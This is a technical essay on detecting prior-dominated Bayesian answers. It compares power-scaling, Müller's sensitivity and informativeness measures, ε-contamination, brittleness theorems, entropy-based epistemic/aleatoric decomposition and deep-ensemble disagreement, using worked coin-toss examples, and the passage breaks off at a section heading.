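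Power-scaling moves the estimate by only 0.005 for the coin with the Beta(95, 5) prior. It makes a prior narrower or wider but cannot simply move it elsewhere, so a confident prior stays centred near its original value. The distance measure still reflects the narrower spread. Someone who looks only at the estimate could conclude that 0.95 is robust, even though a Beta(2, 8) prior gives 0.20.

The method does not flag the untossed coin with the flat prior. The density of Beta(1, 1) is 1 everywhere, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. With no tosses, the likelihood is constant too, so both sensitivities are exactly zero, a combination the method does not cover. Kallioinen and colleagues expect such cases to show up as problems in fitting the model, but a program fits this model without any problems.

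The problem remains after a few tosses. After one head in two tosses, the flat prior still has zero sensitivity, so neither of the package's messages appears, because both require high sensitivity. Yet replacing the flat prior with a Beta(2, 8) prior would move the answer from 0.50 to 0.25.

Whether a prior is flat also depends on how the analyst writes the model. A flat prior on the probability of heads, θ, is not flat on the log-odds, log[θ / (1 − θ)]. Squaring the prior density on the log-odds scale would give the equivalent of a Beta(2, 2) prior on θ, so the same untossed coin would now show prior sensitivity, even though the analyst's beliefs about it have not changed.

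Even when a prior isn't flat, testing small changes to it can fail to reveal the effect of a large change. In a study of a treatment for ear infections in 50 children, Kallioinen and colleagues deliberately tried an unreasonable prior for how much the children differ. Power-scaling flagged that parameter but not the treatment effects, even though the treatment effects differed from those under more reasonable priors.

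One remedy is to compare the original prior with others of a different shape. Sugasawa (2024), in *Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit*, derives a way to do this from the existing draws. If r is the new prior density divided by the old one, then the Hellinger distance H between the two posteriors, which runs from 0 to 1, satisfies

H² = 1 − E[√r] / √E[r]

where E is the average over the original posterior. For a change from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 8), H is 0.52 for the untossed coin and 0.07 for the coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. This finds the dependence that power-scaling missed, but the analyst has to think of Beta(2, 8) first. Sugasawa also advises starting with the wider prior and reweighting towards the narrower one, because estimates can become unstable in the other direction.

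### Müller's measures

In a model with many parameters, the estimate of one parameter can depend on the prior for another. Müller (2012), in *Measuring prior sensitivity and prior informativeness in large Bayesian models*, tests for this by slightly shifting each parameter's prior mean and measuring how far the posterior means move.

For one parameter, the derivative of the posterior mean with respect to the prior mean is

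J = posterior variance / prior variance

provided that the prior shifts in a particular way, which for a normal prior is a plain move to the left or right. If J is 1, the whole shift passes through to the answer. If J is 0, none of it does. In the example with measurements averaging 2, J is 0.50 after one measurement and 0.01 after a hundred.

Müller defines two measures from this derivative. *Prior sensitivity* (PS) is J times the prior standard deviation, or approximately how far the answer moves when the prior mean moves by one prior standard deviation. *Prior informativeness* (PI) is J capped at 1, and indicates the fraction of the answer's information that came from the prior.

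With only one parameter, J is just one minus the shrinkage, so PI adds nothing to the earlier test. With several parameters, Müller replaces the variances with covariance matrices, Σ_prior and Σ_post. If the vector v picks out the quantity of interest, then

PS = √(v′ Σ_post Σ_prior⁻¹ Σ_post v)

PI = 1 − v′ Σ_prior v / [v′ Σ_prior (Σ_prior − Σ_post)⁻¹ Σ_prior v]

The PS formula finds the combination of shifts in all the prior means that changes the answer most. PI estimates how much can be learned about the quantity from the data alone, without using the priors on the other parameters. The PI formula requires the data to reduce the variance of every combination of parameters. If the data do not reduce it for some combination, PI is 1 for almost any quantity that depends on that combination.

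In slides with the same title, Müller illustrates the difference with two measurements:

Y₁ = θ₁ + 10ε₁ + ε₂/10

Y₂ = θ₂ + 10ε₁ − ε₂/10

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise terms with variance 1, θ₁ and θ₂ have independent N(0, 1) priors, and only θ₁ is of interest. Y₁ alone is almost useless because its noise has a variance of about 100, so it reduces the variance of θ₁ only from 1 to 0.99.

Using both measurements reduces the variance to about 0.5, which looks like substantial learning. The large noise term 10ε₁ is the same in both, so subtracting Y₂ from Y₁ removes it and leaves a precise measurement of θ₁ − θ₂, with a noise variance of only 0.04. The data thus determine the difference between the parameters well but hardly constrain their general level. Any prior information about θ₂ then becomes information about θ₁.

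The variance of θ₁ would stay at 0.99 if the prior on θ₂ were extremely wide, and would fall to 0.04 if the prior fixed θ₂ at zero. A tight prior on θ₂ therefore makes θ₁ look well measured. Moving the prior mean of θ₁ by 1 moves the estimate of θ₁ by about 0.51, and moving the prior mean of θ₂ by 1 moves that estimate by another 0.49. PI is 0.99, while the variance ratio wrongly suggests that the prior supplied only about half of the information.

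PI also distinguishes two cases from the previous section that both had a shrinkage of 0.50. For the sensor fault, PI is 1. For the coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses and a Beta(500, 500) prior, PI is 0.50, because the prior has as much weight as the tosses. That coin's PS is only 0.008, so a slightly different prior would hardly change the answer. The prior can therefore strongly influence an answer even when the answer is not sensitive to small changes in the prior.

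Müller applied both measures to the Smets-Wouters model of the American economy. For wage stickiness, the variance ratio was 0.43, but PI was 0.75. Shifting the prior for wage stickiness by one prior standard deviation moved its estimate by 0.043. The same size of shift in the prior for a different parameter, which describes how labour supply responds to wages, moved the wage stickiness estimate by 0.027.

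The model's predictions were less sensitive to the prior than many of its parameters were. Müller found that the prior played a fairly small role in how the modelled economy responds to the main shocks, because those responses depend mostly on parameters that the data determine well.

In a smaller model of the economy, by Thomas Lubik and Frank Schorfheide, the data contained little information about people's aversion to risk. When Müller kept the prior mean at 2 but raised the prior variance from 0.25 to 2, the posterior mean rose from 3.19 to 13.2.

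PS is a *local* measure of the effect of small changes to the original prior, and it scales those changes by the prior's own width. For the untossed coin with a Beta(95, 5) prior, one prior standard deviation is 0.022, so the range based on PS is 0.93 to 0.97. The mean of Beta(2, 8) is about 35 of those standard deviations away. An overconfident prior can therefore make the answer look stable under PS, although PI, which is 1 here, still reveals the problem.

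### The range of answers over a class of priors

*Global* methods find the lowest and highest answers given by any prior in a class of reasonable priors. This is straightforward for a coin, but Roos and colleagues consider it impractical for complex hierarchical models and favour local methods there.

One common class, ε-contamination, allows for the possibility that the original prior π is partly wrong:

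new prior = (1 − ε) × π + ε × q

Here q can be any distribution at all, and ε is the share of belief that the analyst is willing to reassign. Bayes' rule then changes the shares according to how well each component predicted the data. If m(π) and m(q) are the probabilities that the two components give to the data, the posterior share of q is

ε × m(q) / [(1 − ε) × m(π) + ε × m(q)]

The extreme answers occur when q puts all its weight on a single value.

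With ε = 0.1, the answer for the untossed coin with a Beta(95, 5) prior ranges from 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955, because there are no data to change the shares. For the coin with 900 heads in 1,000 tosses and a flat prior, the answer ranges only from 0.891 to 0.908. A well-chosen q can receive more than half of the posterior weight here, because it can predict the tosses much better than the flat prior does. But only values close to 0.90 predict the tosses well, so the answer still barely moves.

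When a question is unidentified, the class can be limited to priors that differ only in the part that the data can never correct. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, keep one prior for everything that the data can determine, allow every possible prior for the rest, and report the resulting range of posterior means. In the survey with non-respondents, this would give the whole range of 60% to 80%. That range accurately reflects what the survey shows, but it may be too wide to help, especially if there are good reasons to think that non-respondents resemble everyone else.

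### Brittleness

A class of priors can seem modest and still allow almost any answer. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan proved theorems to this effect in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) and summarised them in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013).

The theorems concern data on a continuous scale, such as lengths, recorded to finite precision. One theorem measures how close two models are by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It covers every alternative within some small total variation of a given model and its prior. If the measurements are precise enough, the posterior estimates across these alternatives span the entire range of values possible under the original prior, however small the allowed change and however many observations there are. The theorem requires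 only weak conditions, which most standard models meet.

A second theorem covers analysts who specify only some features of the prior, such as beliefs about the first ten moments of a distribution (its mean, its spread and so on). Priors that share those features can again give almost any answer. But Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, as with coin tosses, or when only a limited number of features remain unspecified.

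Owhadi and colleagues show how this happens when estimating the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation at 0.5. A parameter θ controls how far the distribution leans towards 1. The original model gives a posterior estimate of 0.5. The altered model differs only in a very narrow gap around 0.5, where the density falls to a billionth of its original value whenever θ is below 0.999. The gap is so narrow that the two models give almost the same probability to every event. But the observation lies inside the gap, so under the altered model it is nearly impossible unless θ is at least 0.999, and the estimate jumps to almost 1. A similar gap can move the estimate to almost 0.

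Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but deny that it matters in practice. They give an example with four observations, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, for which the ordinary estimate is 0.26. Pushing the estimate above 0.99 requires making tiny holes at those four points in every distribution with θ below 0.99. The data then rule out all of those distributions, and the ones left assign a probability of about 10⁻³⁸ to getting four observations this low. The holes can only be placed after seeing the data, and even then nobody would believe in them. Wallstrom and Higdon argue that a model isn't a plausible alternative just because it is close to the original in total variation.

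Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, makes related objections to a companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013). Evans argues that real measurements always have limited precision and range, so real statistical problems are finite and continuous distributions are convenient approximations to them. Evans also argues that the class of priors may be too large. A class that includes priors concentrated on the most extreme values always produces extreme answers, which reveals nothing about the data.

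Owhadi and colleagues respond that the worst prior in any global analysis depends on the data, because the analysis searches for whichever prior moves this particular answer most. If that were a reason to dismiss their result, it would be a reason to dismiss all such analyses. They also tried excluding models that make the data very improbable. In their example, the highest prior estimate of an event's probability is 0.5. If every model must give the data exactly the same probability, the highest posterior estimate is also 0.5, but then no one can learn anything from the data. If the probabilities may range from half to twice a reference value, the highest posterior estimate rises to 0.8, and with a factor of ten it reaches 0.99. Learning from the data requires models that give it different probabilities, and those differences also allow the choice of prior to change the answer so much.

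Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, wrote in December that the challenge was still unanswered, four months after Wallstrom and Higdon's reply. Their reply seems right that no analyst should count the models with holes as reasonable alternatives. But ruling them out requires judging them implausible, and no standard distance between distributions can replace that judgement. The theorems therefore undermine the hope of defining the reasonable priors solely by their mathematical distance from the analyst's own.

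### Which priors to try

The table below shows the range of answers for two coins under different classes of priors. The original answers are 0.950 and 0.899.

| Priors tried | Untossed coin, Beta(95, 5) | 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original raised to powers from 0.5 to 2 | 0.941 to 0.955 | 0.899 |
| Prior mean shifted by one prior standard deviation (Müller's approximation) | 0.928 to 0.972 | 0.899 to 0.900 |
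| ε-contamination with ε = 0.1 | 0.855 to 0.955 | 0.891 to 0.908 |
| Original raised to powers from 0 to 1 | 0.500 to 0.950 | 0.899 |
| Original and Beta(2, 8) | 0.200 to 0.950 | 0.893 to 0.899 |
| Every possible prior | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The trial-design paper uses the fourth class to test decisions made partway through a trial. Gradually reducing the power to zero weakens the prior until it is flat, and takes little more work than power-scaling near one. This test reveals the untossed coin's dependence on Beta(95, 5), but a coin that starts with a flat prior would pass again.

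Both coins look robust under the narrowest class of priors, and neither does under the widest. The classes in between separate the coins by amounts that depend on which priors each class includes. "Robust to the prior" therefore has no meaning until the analyst says which priors were tried. A prior-dominated answer can pass any test whose priors all share the same mistaken assumption.

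## What does splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts reveal?

Uncertainty decomposition divides the reasoner's current uncertainty about the next outcome into an *epistemic* part, which comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true, and an *aleatoric* part, which would remain even if the reasoner knew. It needs no alternative priors. If the evidence hasn't settled a question, the epistemic part should be large.

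### Entropy and the mutual-information term

The usual decomposition relies on *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy is zero if p is 0 or 1, and it is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats. (This is the same as one bit.)

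If a reasoner knows that a coin is fair, the next toss has an entropy of 0.693, all of it aleatoric. Now suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The predicted probability of heads is still 0.5 and the entropy is still 0.693, but all of the uncertainty is now epistemic, because anyone who knew which coin it was could predict the toss perfectly.

Most beliefs fall between these extremes. The general formula is

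entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual-information term

Each hypothesis makes its own prediction, and the averages weight the hypotheses by their current probabilities. For a coin, the left side is H applied to the mean of θ, and the first term on the right is the mean of H(θ). The *mutual-information term* is the difference between them, which equals how much the reasoner would learn, on average, about which hypothesis is true by seeing the next outcome. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) describe in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* how researchers came to treat the first term on the right as the aleatoric part and the mutual-information term as the epistemic part.

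One advantage of this measure is that it applies to a question rather than a parameter. In the decay example, every surviving pair of p and q gives the same future course of x, so the term is zero for that question. It is positive for the question of what would happen if someone lowered p by one, because the pairs give different answers.

### The reference coins

The table shows the decomposition, in nats, for the five reference cases. The last column gives each answer under its original prior, then under Beta(2, 8).

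| Evidence and prior | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual-information term | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, Beta(1, 1) | 0.327 | 0.326 | 0.0005 | 0.90, 0.89 |
| 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, Beta(1, 1) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0005 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1 head in 2 tosses, Beta(1, 1) | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.11 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| Untossed coin, Beta(1, 1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.19 | 0.50, 0.20 |
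| Untossed coin, Beta(95, 5) | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.005 | 0.95, 0.20 |

The term works well in the first four cases. It separates the three answers of 0.50, ranks them correctly, and detects the untossed coin with a flat prior, which power-scaling missed.

The mutual-information term fails seriously in the fifth case. Nobody has tossed this coin, and its answer depends on the prior more than any other in the table, yet its term is about a fortieth of that of the untossed coin with a flat prior. A cut-off of 0.01 would pass it along with the two coins tossed a thousand times each.

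This is because the term measures only how concentrated the belief is. For a Beta(a, b) belief it is roughly 1 / [2(a + b + 1)], and a + b includes both real tosses and the imaginary ones in the prior. Suppose someone starts with a flat prior and sees 94 heads in 98 tosses. Their posterior is Beta(95, 5), the same belief held by the reasoner who started with a Beta(95, 5) prior and saw no tosses. Since the two beliefs are identical, no formula that takes only the current belief as input can distinguish them. Changing both priors to Beta(2, 8) would distinguish them, because the estimate would be 0.89 for the coin with 98 tosses and 0.20 for the untossed coin.

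This applies to more than one formula. In the Bayesian approach, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes it, epistemic uncertainty is a property of the posterior and is higher when the posterior is less concentrated. Any measure of that kind will fail to flag an overconfident prior.

The epistemic term can also be high when an answer isn't prior-dominated. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and the reasoner has counted them. For a coin drawn at random, the predicted probability of heads is 0.50 and the term takes its maximum value of 0.693. The answer isn't prior-dominated, because no other prior would be reasonable given the count. The term is high only because learning which coin was drawn would settle the result.

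### Young's two-region construction

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In a much-cited 2017 paper, Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal call it "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) still describe it as reducible by adding training data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition contradicts the mutual-information term.

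The proof uses an example with two regions, X = 0 and X = 1, and a hidden bit J that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Labels at X = 0 are fair coin flips whatever J is, while labels at X = 1 always equal J. The task is to predict the label at X = 1, but all the training data come from X = 0, and no amount of it reveals J.

Any set of labels from X = 0 is equally probable under both values of J, so each value keeps its probability of one half. The prediction at X = 1 stays at 0.5, with an entropy of ln 2. J determines the label at X = 1, so the average entropy given J is zero. The mutual-information term is therefore ln 2, however many training examples come from X = 0. A single label from X = 1 would reduce it to zero.

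The measure and the definition of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. By the measure, all of the uncertainty is epistemic and the aleatoric part is zero. But epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that more training data can remove, and here more data never removes any. In a two-way split, all of it would then have to be aleatoric.

Defenders of the definition can reply that some kind of data could, in principle, reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young accepts that most practitioners would say this if asked. The definition then holds, but whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends on which data one is allowed to collect. In practice, practitioners often assume that the new data will be of the same kind as the old. For example, some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same source, and researchers often validate an estimator by showing that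 its values fall as the training set grows.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) had also argued that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on how one gathers data. Young adds a concrete case in which the usual definition and the usual measure give opposite results.

A softer version of the example, which allows training data from X = 1, behaves similarly. In it, the label at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time. The term then starts at 0.368 nats, and labels from X = 0 still never reduce it. Labels from X = 1 do, and Young derives bounds on how quickly. Here, k of them bring the average term down to at most 0.6^k, which is 0.006 after ten.

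Suppose next that one training example in a million comes from X = 1. More training data would now eventually settle the question, so the definition technically holds again. But by Young's bound, about 780,000 examples would still leave an average of at least 0.09 nats. Like the weakly identified Phillips curve, the question is identified in principle but not in practice.

### A three-way split

Young keeps the aleatoric part and divides the epistemic part in two. *Sample-reducible* uncertainty disappears with unlimited data from the existing source, while *mechanism-reducible* uncertainty disappears only with data from a new source. Calculating the two requires finding how low the mutual-information term can go with unlimited data from the existing source, and how low it can go when the new source is also available.

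The table applies this to the coins, with values in nats. The existing source is more tosses of whichever coin the reasoner has already tossed, and the new source is tosses of the second coin.

| Question | Aleatoric | Sample-reducible | Mechanism-reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin, 1 head in 2 tosses, Beta(1, 1) | 0.583 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Untossed second coin, Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.193 |
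| Untossed second coin, Beta(95, 5) | 0.194 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Young's construction without noise | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

This is an improvement because the mutual-information term alone does not show which kind of data a question needs. Young argues that a system that reports a single epistemic number fails to distinguish the need for more data from the need for different data.

It doesn't help with overconfident priors, as the third row shows. The same weakness appears in Young's example if the prior probability that J = 1 is 0.99 instead of 0.5. The training data are as uninformative as before, but the term falls from 0.693 to 0.056.

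Checking the predictor's track record might not reveal the problem either. If J really is a fair bit, then over many such problems the label at X = 1 is 1 half the time, so a predictor that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated even though it has learned nothing about J in any of them.

### What an observation is worth

Young also gives an exact formula for how much a new observation Z reduces the mutual-information term on average. Write I(J; Z) for the information that Z carries about the hypothesis J, given the data so far, and Y for the outcome in question. Then

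average reduction = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The second term is the information that Z would still carry about J for someone who already knew Y. The formula follows from counting the information that Y and Z jointly carry about J in two orders:

I(J; Z) + I(J; Y | Z) = I(J; Y) + I(J; Z | Y)

Rearranging gives I(J; Y) − I(J; Y | Z), the reduction in the mutual-information term, on one side.

In the two-region construction without noise, a label from X = 1 reveals J, so the first term is ln 2. Someone who already knew the answer at X = 1 would know J and learn nothing more from the label, so the second term is zero. The value of the observation is therefore ln 2. For a label from X = 0, both terms are zero, so its value is zero.

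The value can also be negative. Let J and Y be two independent fair bits, and let Z reveal only whether they are the same. Before Z is observed, knowing J would not help to predict Y, so the mutual-information term, which is the epistemic part, is zero. Afterward, anyone who knew J could work out Y, so the term rises to its maximum, ln 2. The reasoner's total uncertainty about Y stays at ln 2 throughout, but learning J would now remove it.

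On an unidentified question, data from the existing source carry no information about J by themselves, so the first term of the formula is zero. Such data therefore can't lower the mutual-information term on average, and may raise it. Young confirmed the rise in simulations of a smooth curve that the reasoner can measure only between −3 and 3. Two hypotheses make the same predictions about the curve in that range but different predictions about how widely it swings outside. For a question about the curve's height at 4, the term rose on average from 0.0115 nats with 2 measurements to 0.0145 with 32. The second term of the formula is positive because a measurement near the edge, which can't indicate by itself which hypothesis is right, could do so if the height at 4 were also known.

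By Young's formula, the best observation to collect for a particular question is the one with the largest difference between the two terms. A popular strategy instead collects whichever observation carries the most information about the hypothesis, but an observation can be very informative about J and still leave the term unchanged or even increase it.

### A test that can reject unidentifiability

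Since the term cannot fall on an unidentified question, a clear fall shows that the question is not unidentified. Young turns this into a statistical test for cases where the prior is known. The analyst draws hypotheses from the prior, simulates many small and many large datasets from them, calculates the mutual-information term for each dataset, and compares the two averages. The test rejects unidentifiability if the average for the larger datasets is lower by more than

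t₁ + t₂, where tᵢ = ln M × √[ln(2/α) / (2mᵢ)]

Here M is the number of hypotheses, m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of simulated datasets of each size, and α is the acceptable probability of rejecting wrongly. With two hypotheses, 8,000 datasets of each size and α = 0.05, the average must fall by more than 0.021 nats.

Young ran the test ten times on each of two models, comparing datasets of 2 and 24 measurements for a question about the curve's height at 8. In the unidentifiable model, the hypotheses again differed only outside the measured range. The term's average change was zero to five decimal places, and the test rejected in none of the ten runs. In the identifiable model, the hypotheses differed in how widely the whole curve swings, so the measurements could distinguish them. The term fell by 0.036 on average, and the test rejected in all ten runs.

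The test works in only one direction. A term that looks flat doesn't prove that a question is unidentified, because it may be falling too slowly to notice. In another of Young's models, the term rose until there were about 12 measurements and then fell, so comparing 2 measurements with 12 would have missed the fall. The rival hypotheses must also disagree about the question, or the term will be zero throughout.

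An overconfident prior also causes trouble here. If a coin's bias has a Beta(95, 5) prior, the bias is clearly identified because tossing the coin would settle it. But the epistemic term starts at 0.005, so it cannot fall by 0.021. An analyst would need roughly twenty times as many simulated datasets to have any chance of detecting its fall.

The most restrictive requirement is a known prior. Without one, the analyst can only estimate the term. The usual estimate for neural networks is disagreement among several trained networks, but Young proves that this disagreement need not track the term at all. Young considers it an open question whether any weaker version of the test could work on a network with an unknown prior.

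### Ignorance or disagreement?

Wimmer and colleagues show that the mutual-information term lacks several properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty ought to have. One is that it should be highest for a flat belief, which people usually take to represent complete ignorance. The term is 0.19 nats for a flat belief about a coin's bias, but 0.69 for the belief that the coin has either two heads or two tails, even though the second belief rules out every bias in between.

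Another of their properties is that the measure should not change if a belief moves along the scale without changing its width. The term lacks this property, since it is 0.027 nats for a belief spread evenly from 30% to 70% and 0.030 nats for one spread evenly from 45% to 85%.

Wimmer and colleagues accept that the mathematics is correct but conclude that the term measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. That seems right, but it is a fairly minor problem for detecting prior-dominated answers, since the term is well above zero for both of the beliefs they compare. Their list of requirements would not fix the more serious problem, because it requires epistemic uncertainty to be zero whenever a belief puts all its weight on one value. A reasoner who is certain, without evidence, that a coin's bias is 0.95 would therefore have no epistemic uncertainty under any measure that meets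 these requirements.

Their criticism of the aleatoric part matters more here. The average entropy is only the reasoner's estimate of how random the outcome is, and it depends on the same belief as the answer. For the untossed coin, it is 0.500 nats under Beta(1, 1), 0.455 under Beta(2, 8) and 0.194 under Beta(95, 5), while the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.693. So when an answer is prior-dominated, a claim that most of its uncertainty is irreducible is likely to be prior-dominated too.

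The same thing happened when Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10. The ambiguity of the test photographs did not change, but the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew. Some of that estimated uncertainty was therefore due to a lack of training data.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also point out that the mutual-information term is an estimate of how far the total entropy will fall with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be badly wrong. After one head in two tosses, the estimated fall is 0.11 nats. If the coin is actually fair, the entropy will not fall at all, and if it lands heads 90% of the time, the entropy will fall by 0.37 nats. The error can be larger for the untossed coin with a Beta(95, 5) prior. If that coin is fair, its total entropy will rise from 0.20 to 0.69 nats with more tosses, although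 the estimate was a small fall.

Even so, the term has worked well in *active learning*, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing examples by this term led to better predictions than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy was often a more accurate estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. Their explanation is that active learning depends on how much the model will learn from the next observation, which the term estimates better than it estimates how much the model would learn from unlimited data. A measure can therefore be useful for choosing data even if it doesn't reliably warn about a particular answer.

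### Learning epistemic uncertainty from a loss

Calculating the decomposition requires a distribution over hypotheses, but an ordinary network gives only one prediction. Some researchers therefore train networks to output a distribution over probabilities, for example by predicting the parameters a and b of a Beta distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that common ways of training such networks do not reward them for representing their uncertainty accurately.

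A network is trained to minimise a *loss*, a penalty for bad predictions. With some losses, a network that predicts ordinary probabilities can minimise its average penalty only by giving the true probability. But here the network has to report how unsure it is about the probability, and the training data contain only outcomes, not correct levels of uncertainty.

One proposed loss averages the penalty over all the probabilities in the reported distribution. With the usual penalties, a spread-out distribution never scores better than a single value at its mean, so the network can minimize the loss by reporting no uncertainty about the probability. For a coin, the loss is lowest when the distribution is a spike at the observed frequency, however many tosses there were. One head in two tosses and 500 heads in 1,000 would both give a spike at 0.50, with a mutual-information term of zero.

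Another loss adds a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. This prevents the spike, but λ then determines how much uncertainty the network reports. If the rest of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the outcome, and the penalty applies to every training example, the network minimizes its loss by reporting the posterior that 1/λ tosses of a coin would justify. With λ = 0.1, that is ten tosses, so both coins would get a Beta(6, 6) distribution and an epistemic term of 0.04, when the correct values are 0.11 and 0.0005.

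In simulations of ten tosses of a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues found that the best report shifted from complete certainty to a nearly flat distribution as λ rose from 0.00001 to 10. Their theorems cover values of λ that are too small or too large, but may not cover some values in between. A researcher could lower λ as the data accumulate. Setting λ to one divided by the number of tosses gives exactly the right posterior for a coin, but the right value for a network would depend on how many training examples bear on the question, which is what the researcher was hoping to learn from the network.

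### Conflicting definitions and the case for keeping the split

By the time researchers applied these ideas to language models, "epistemic" and "aleatoric" had many meanings. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought and show that they disagree even about a coin that has either two heads or two tails. One school defines epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, which puts it at its maximum here. Another defines it as the number of hypotheses that remain, which puts it close to its minimum, because only two are left. A third defines it by how far the question is from the training data, so the level of uncertainty depends on what data there were.

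Kirchhof and colleagues do not discuss one advantage of using distance from the data to find prior-dominated answers, which is that the distance does not depend on how confident the prior is. A coin with no tosses is far from the data whether its prior is Beta(1, 1) or the more confident Beta(95, 5). But someone still has to decide which data count as near, for example whether to include tosses of another coin from the same mint.

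The two parts are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which the estimates of the two parts had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. Reporting both estimates adds very little when they rank questions in almost the same order.

The distinction is even less clear for chatbots. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible given only that message, but reducible if the chatbot can ask which country the user means. Young's proof shows the same dependence on available data. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the two-way split too crude for language models and propose four sources of uncertainty instead: the input, the model's parameters, its token probabilities and the way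 it selects its output.

Splitting uncertainty into more categories does not guarantee that each one measures what its name suggests. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) separate input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and randomness in selecting the output. They measured knowledge gaps by disagreement among five fine-tuned copies of a model. On trivia questions, this disagreement scored 0.50 at predicting which answers were wrong for both models tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement across rewordings of the question scored 0.71 and 0.76. A trivia question that the model can't answer is a very clear case of missing knowledge, so the measure of knowledge gaps seems to have failed here.

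The main argument for some kind of split is that different causes of uncertainty call for different responses. If an answer is uncertain because the model lacks evidence, someone can look for more evidence. If competent people would disagree about the answer, more training examples won't help much, and a person may have to make a judgement. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves see value in keeping the two terms, as long as researchers define them and say what they are for.

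*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can track different things. The model reads restaurant reviews and judges features such as the food and the service. Five small prediction heads share one language model, and disagreement among them is the epistemic signal. The aleatoric signal comes from a separate output trained on how often human annotators disagreed.

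In one version of the model, disagreement among the heads correlated with the model's errors at 0.29. The ambiguity output correlated at 0.785 with how often annotators said they could not tell, compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. When the researchers removed the ambiguity output, the 0.785 correlation fell to 0.356 as well, but the correlation between head disagreement and errors hardly changed.

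This is good evidence that separate measurements can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, but weaker evidence for the entropy decomposition, which derives both from one belief. The high correlation also depends on labels that record annotators' disagreement, which most datasets lack. The correlation was only about 0.2 on a collection of emotional texts. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend automating decisions when both signals are low. But if an answer to a clearly worded question comes from an assumption that all five heads inherited from the shared language model, both signals will be low and a system following this recommendation will automate the decision.

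## Does disagreement between networks trained with different random seeds show what the evidence leaves open?

Calculating the mutual-information term requires a known prior, which neural networks lack. The usual substitute is to train the same network several times with different *seeds*, the random numbers that set its starting weights and usually the order of its training examples. Each run should settle on a different one of the many functions that fit the data, so the networks should agree on answers the data determine and disagree on the rest.

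Networks trained with different random seeds tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, but they can agree closely on an answer that none of their data support. How much they disagree depends on training settings as well as on the evidence.

### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) turned this idea into a simple method that trains five networks on the whole dataset, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples, and averages their predicted probabilities. Older ensembles often trained each member on its own random resample of the data. Resampling made the predictions worse in the paper's experiments, possibly because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

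They measured disagreement on an input by summing the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each network's prediction from the average prediction. Dividing this sum by the number of networks gives the mutual-information term, with the networks standing in for the hypotheses.

They tested the recipe on images unlike any in the training data. When networks trained on handwritten digits classified letters, their averaged prediction was much less confident than it was for digits. The gap was wider for larger ensembles. The result was similar when networks trained on photographs of house numbers classified photographs of animals and vehicles.

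The networks agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a handwritten 1. Their training data contained no letters, so their agreement came from a common tendency to treat similar shapes alike. Disagreement does not reveal a *shared error* like this, a mistake that several models make together.

### Giving each network its own prior

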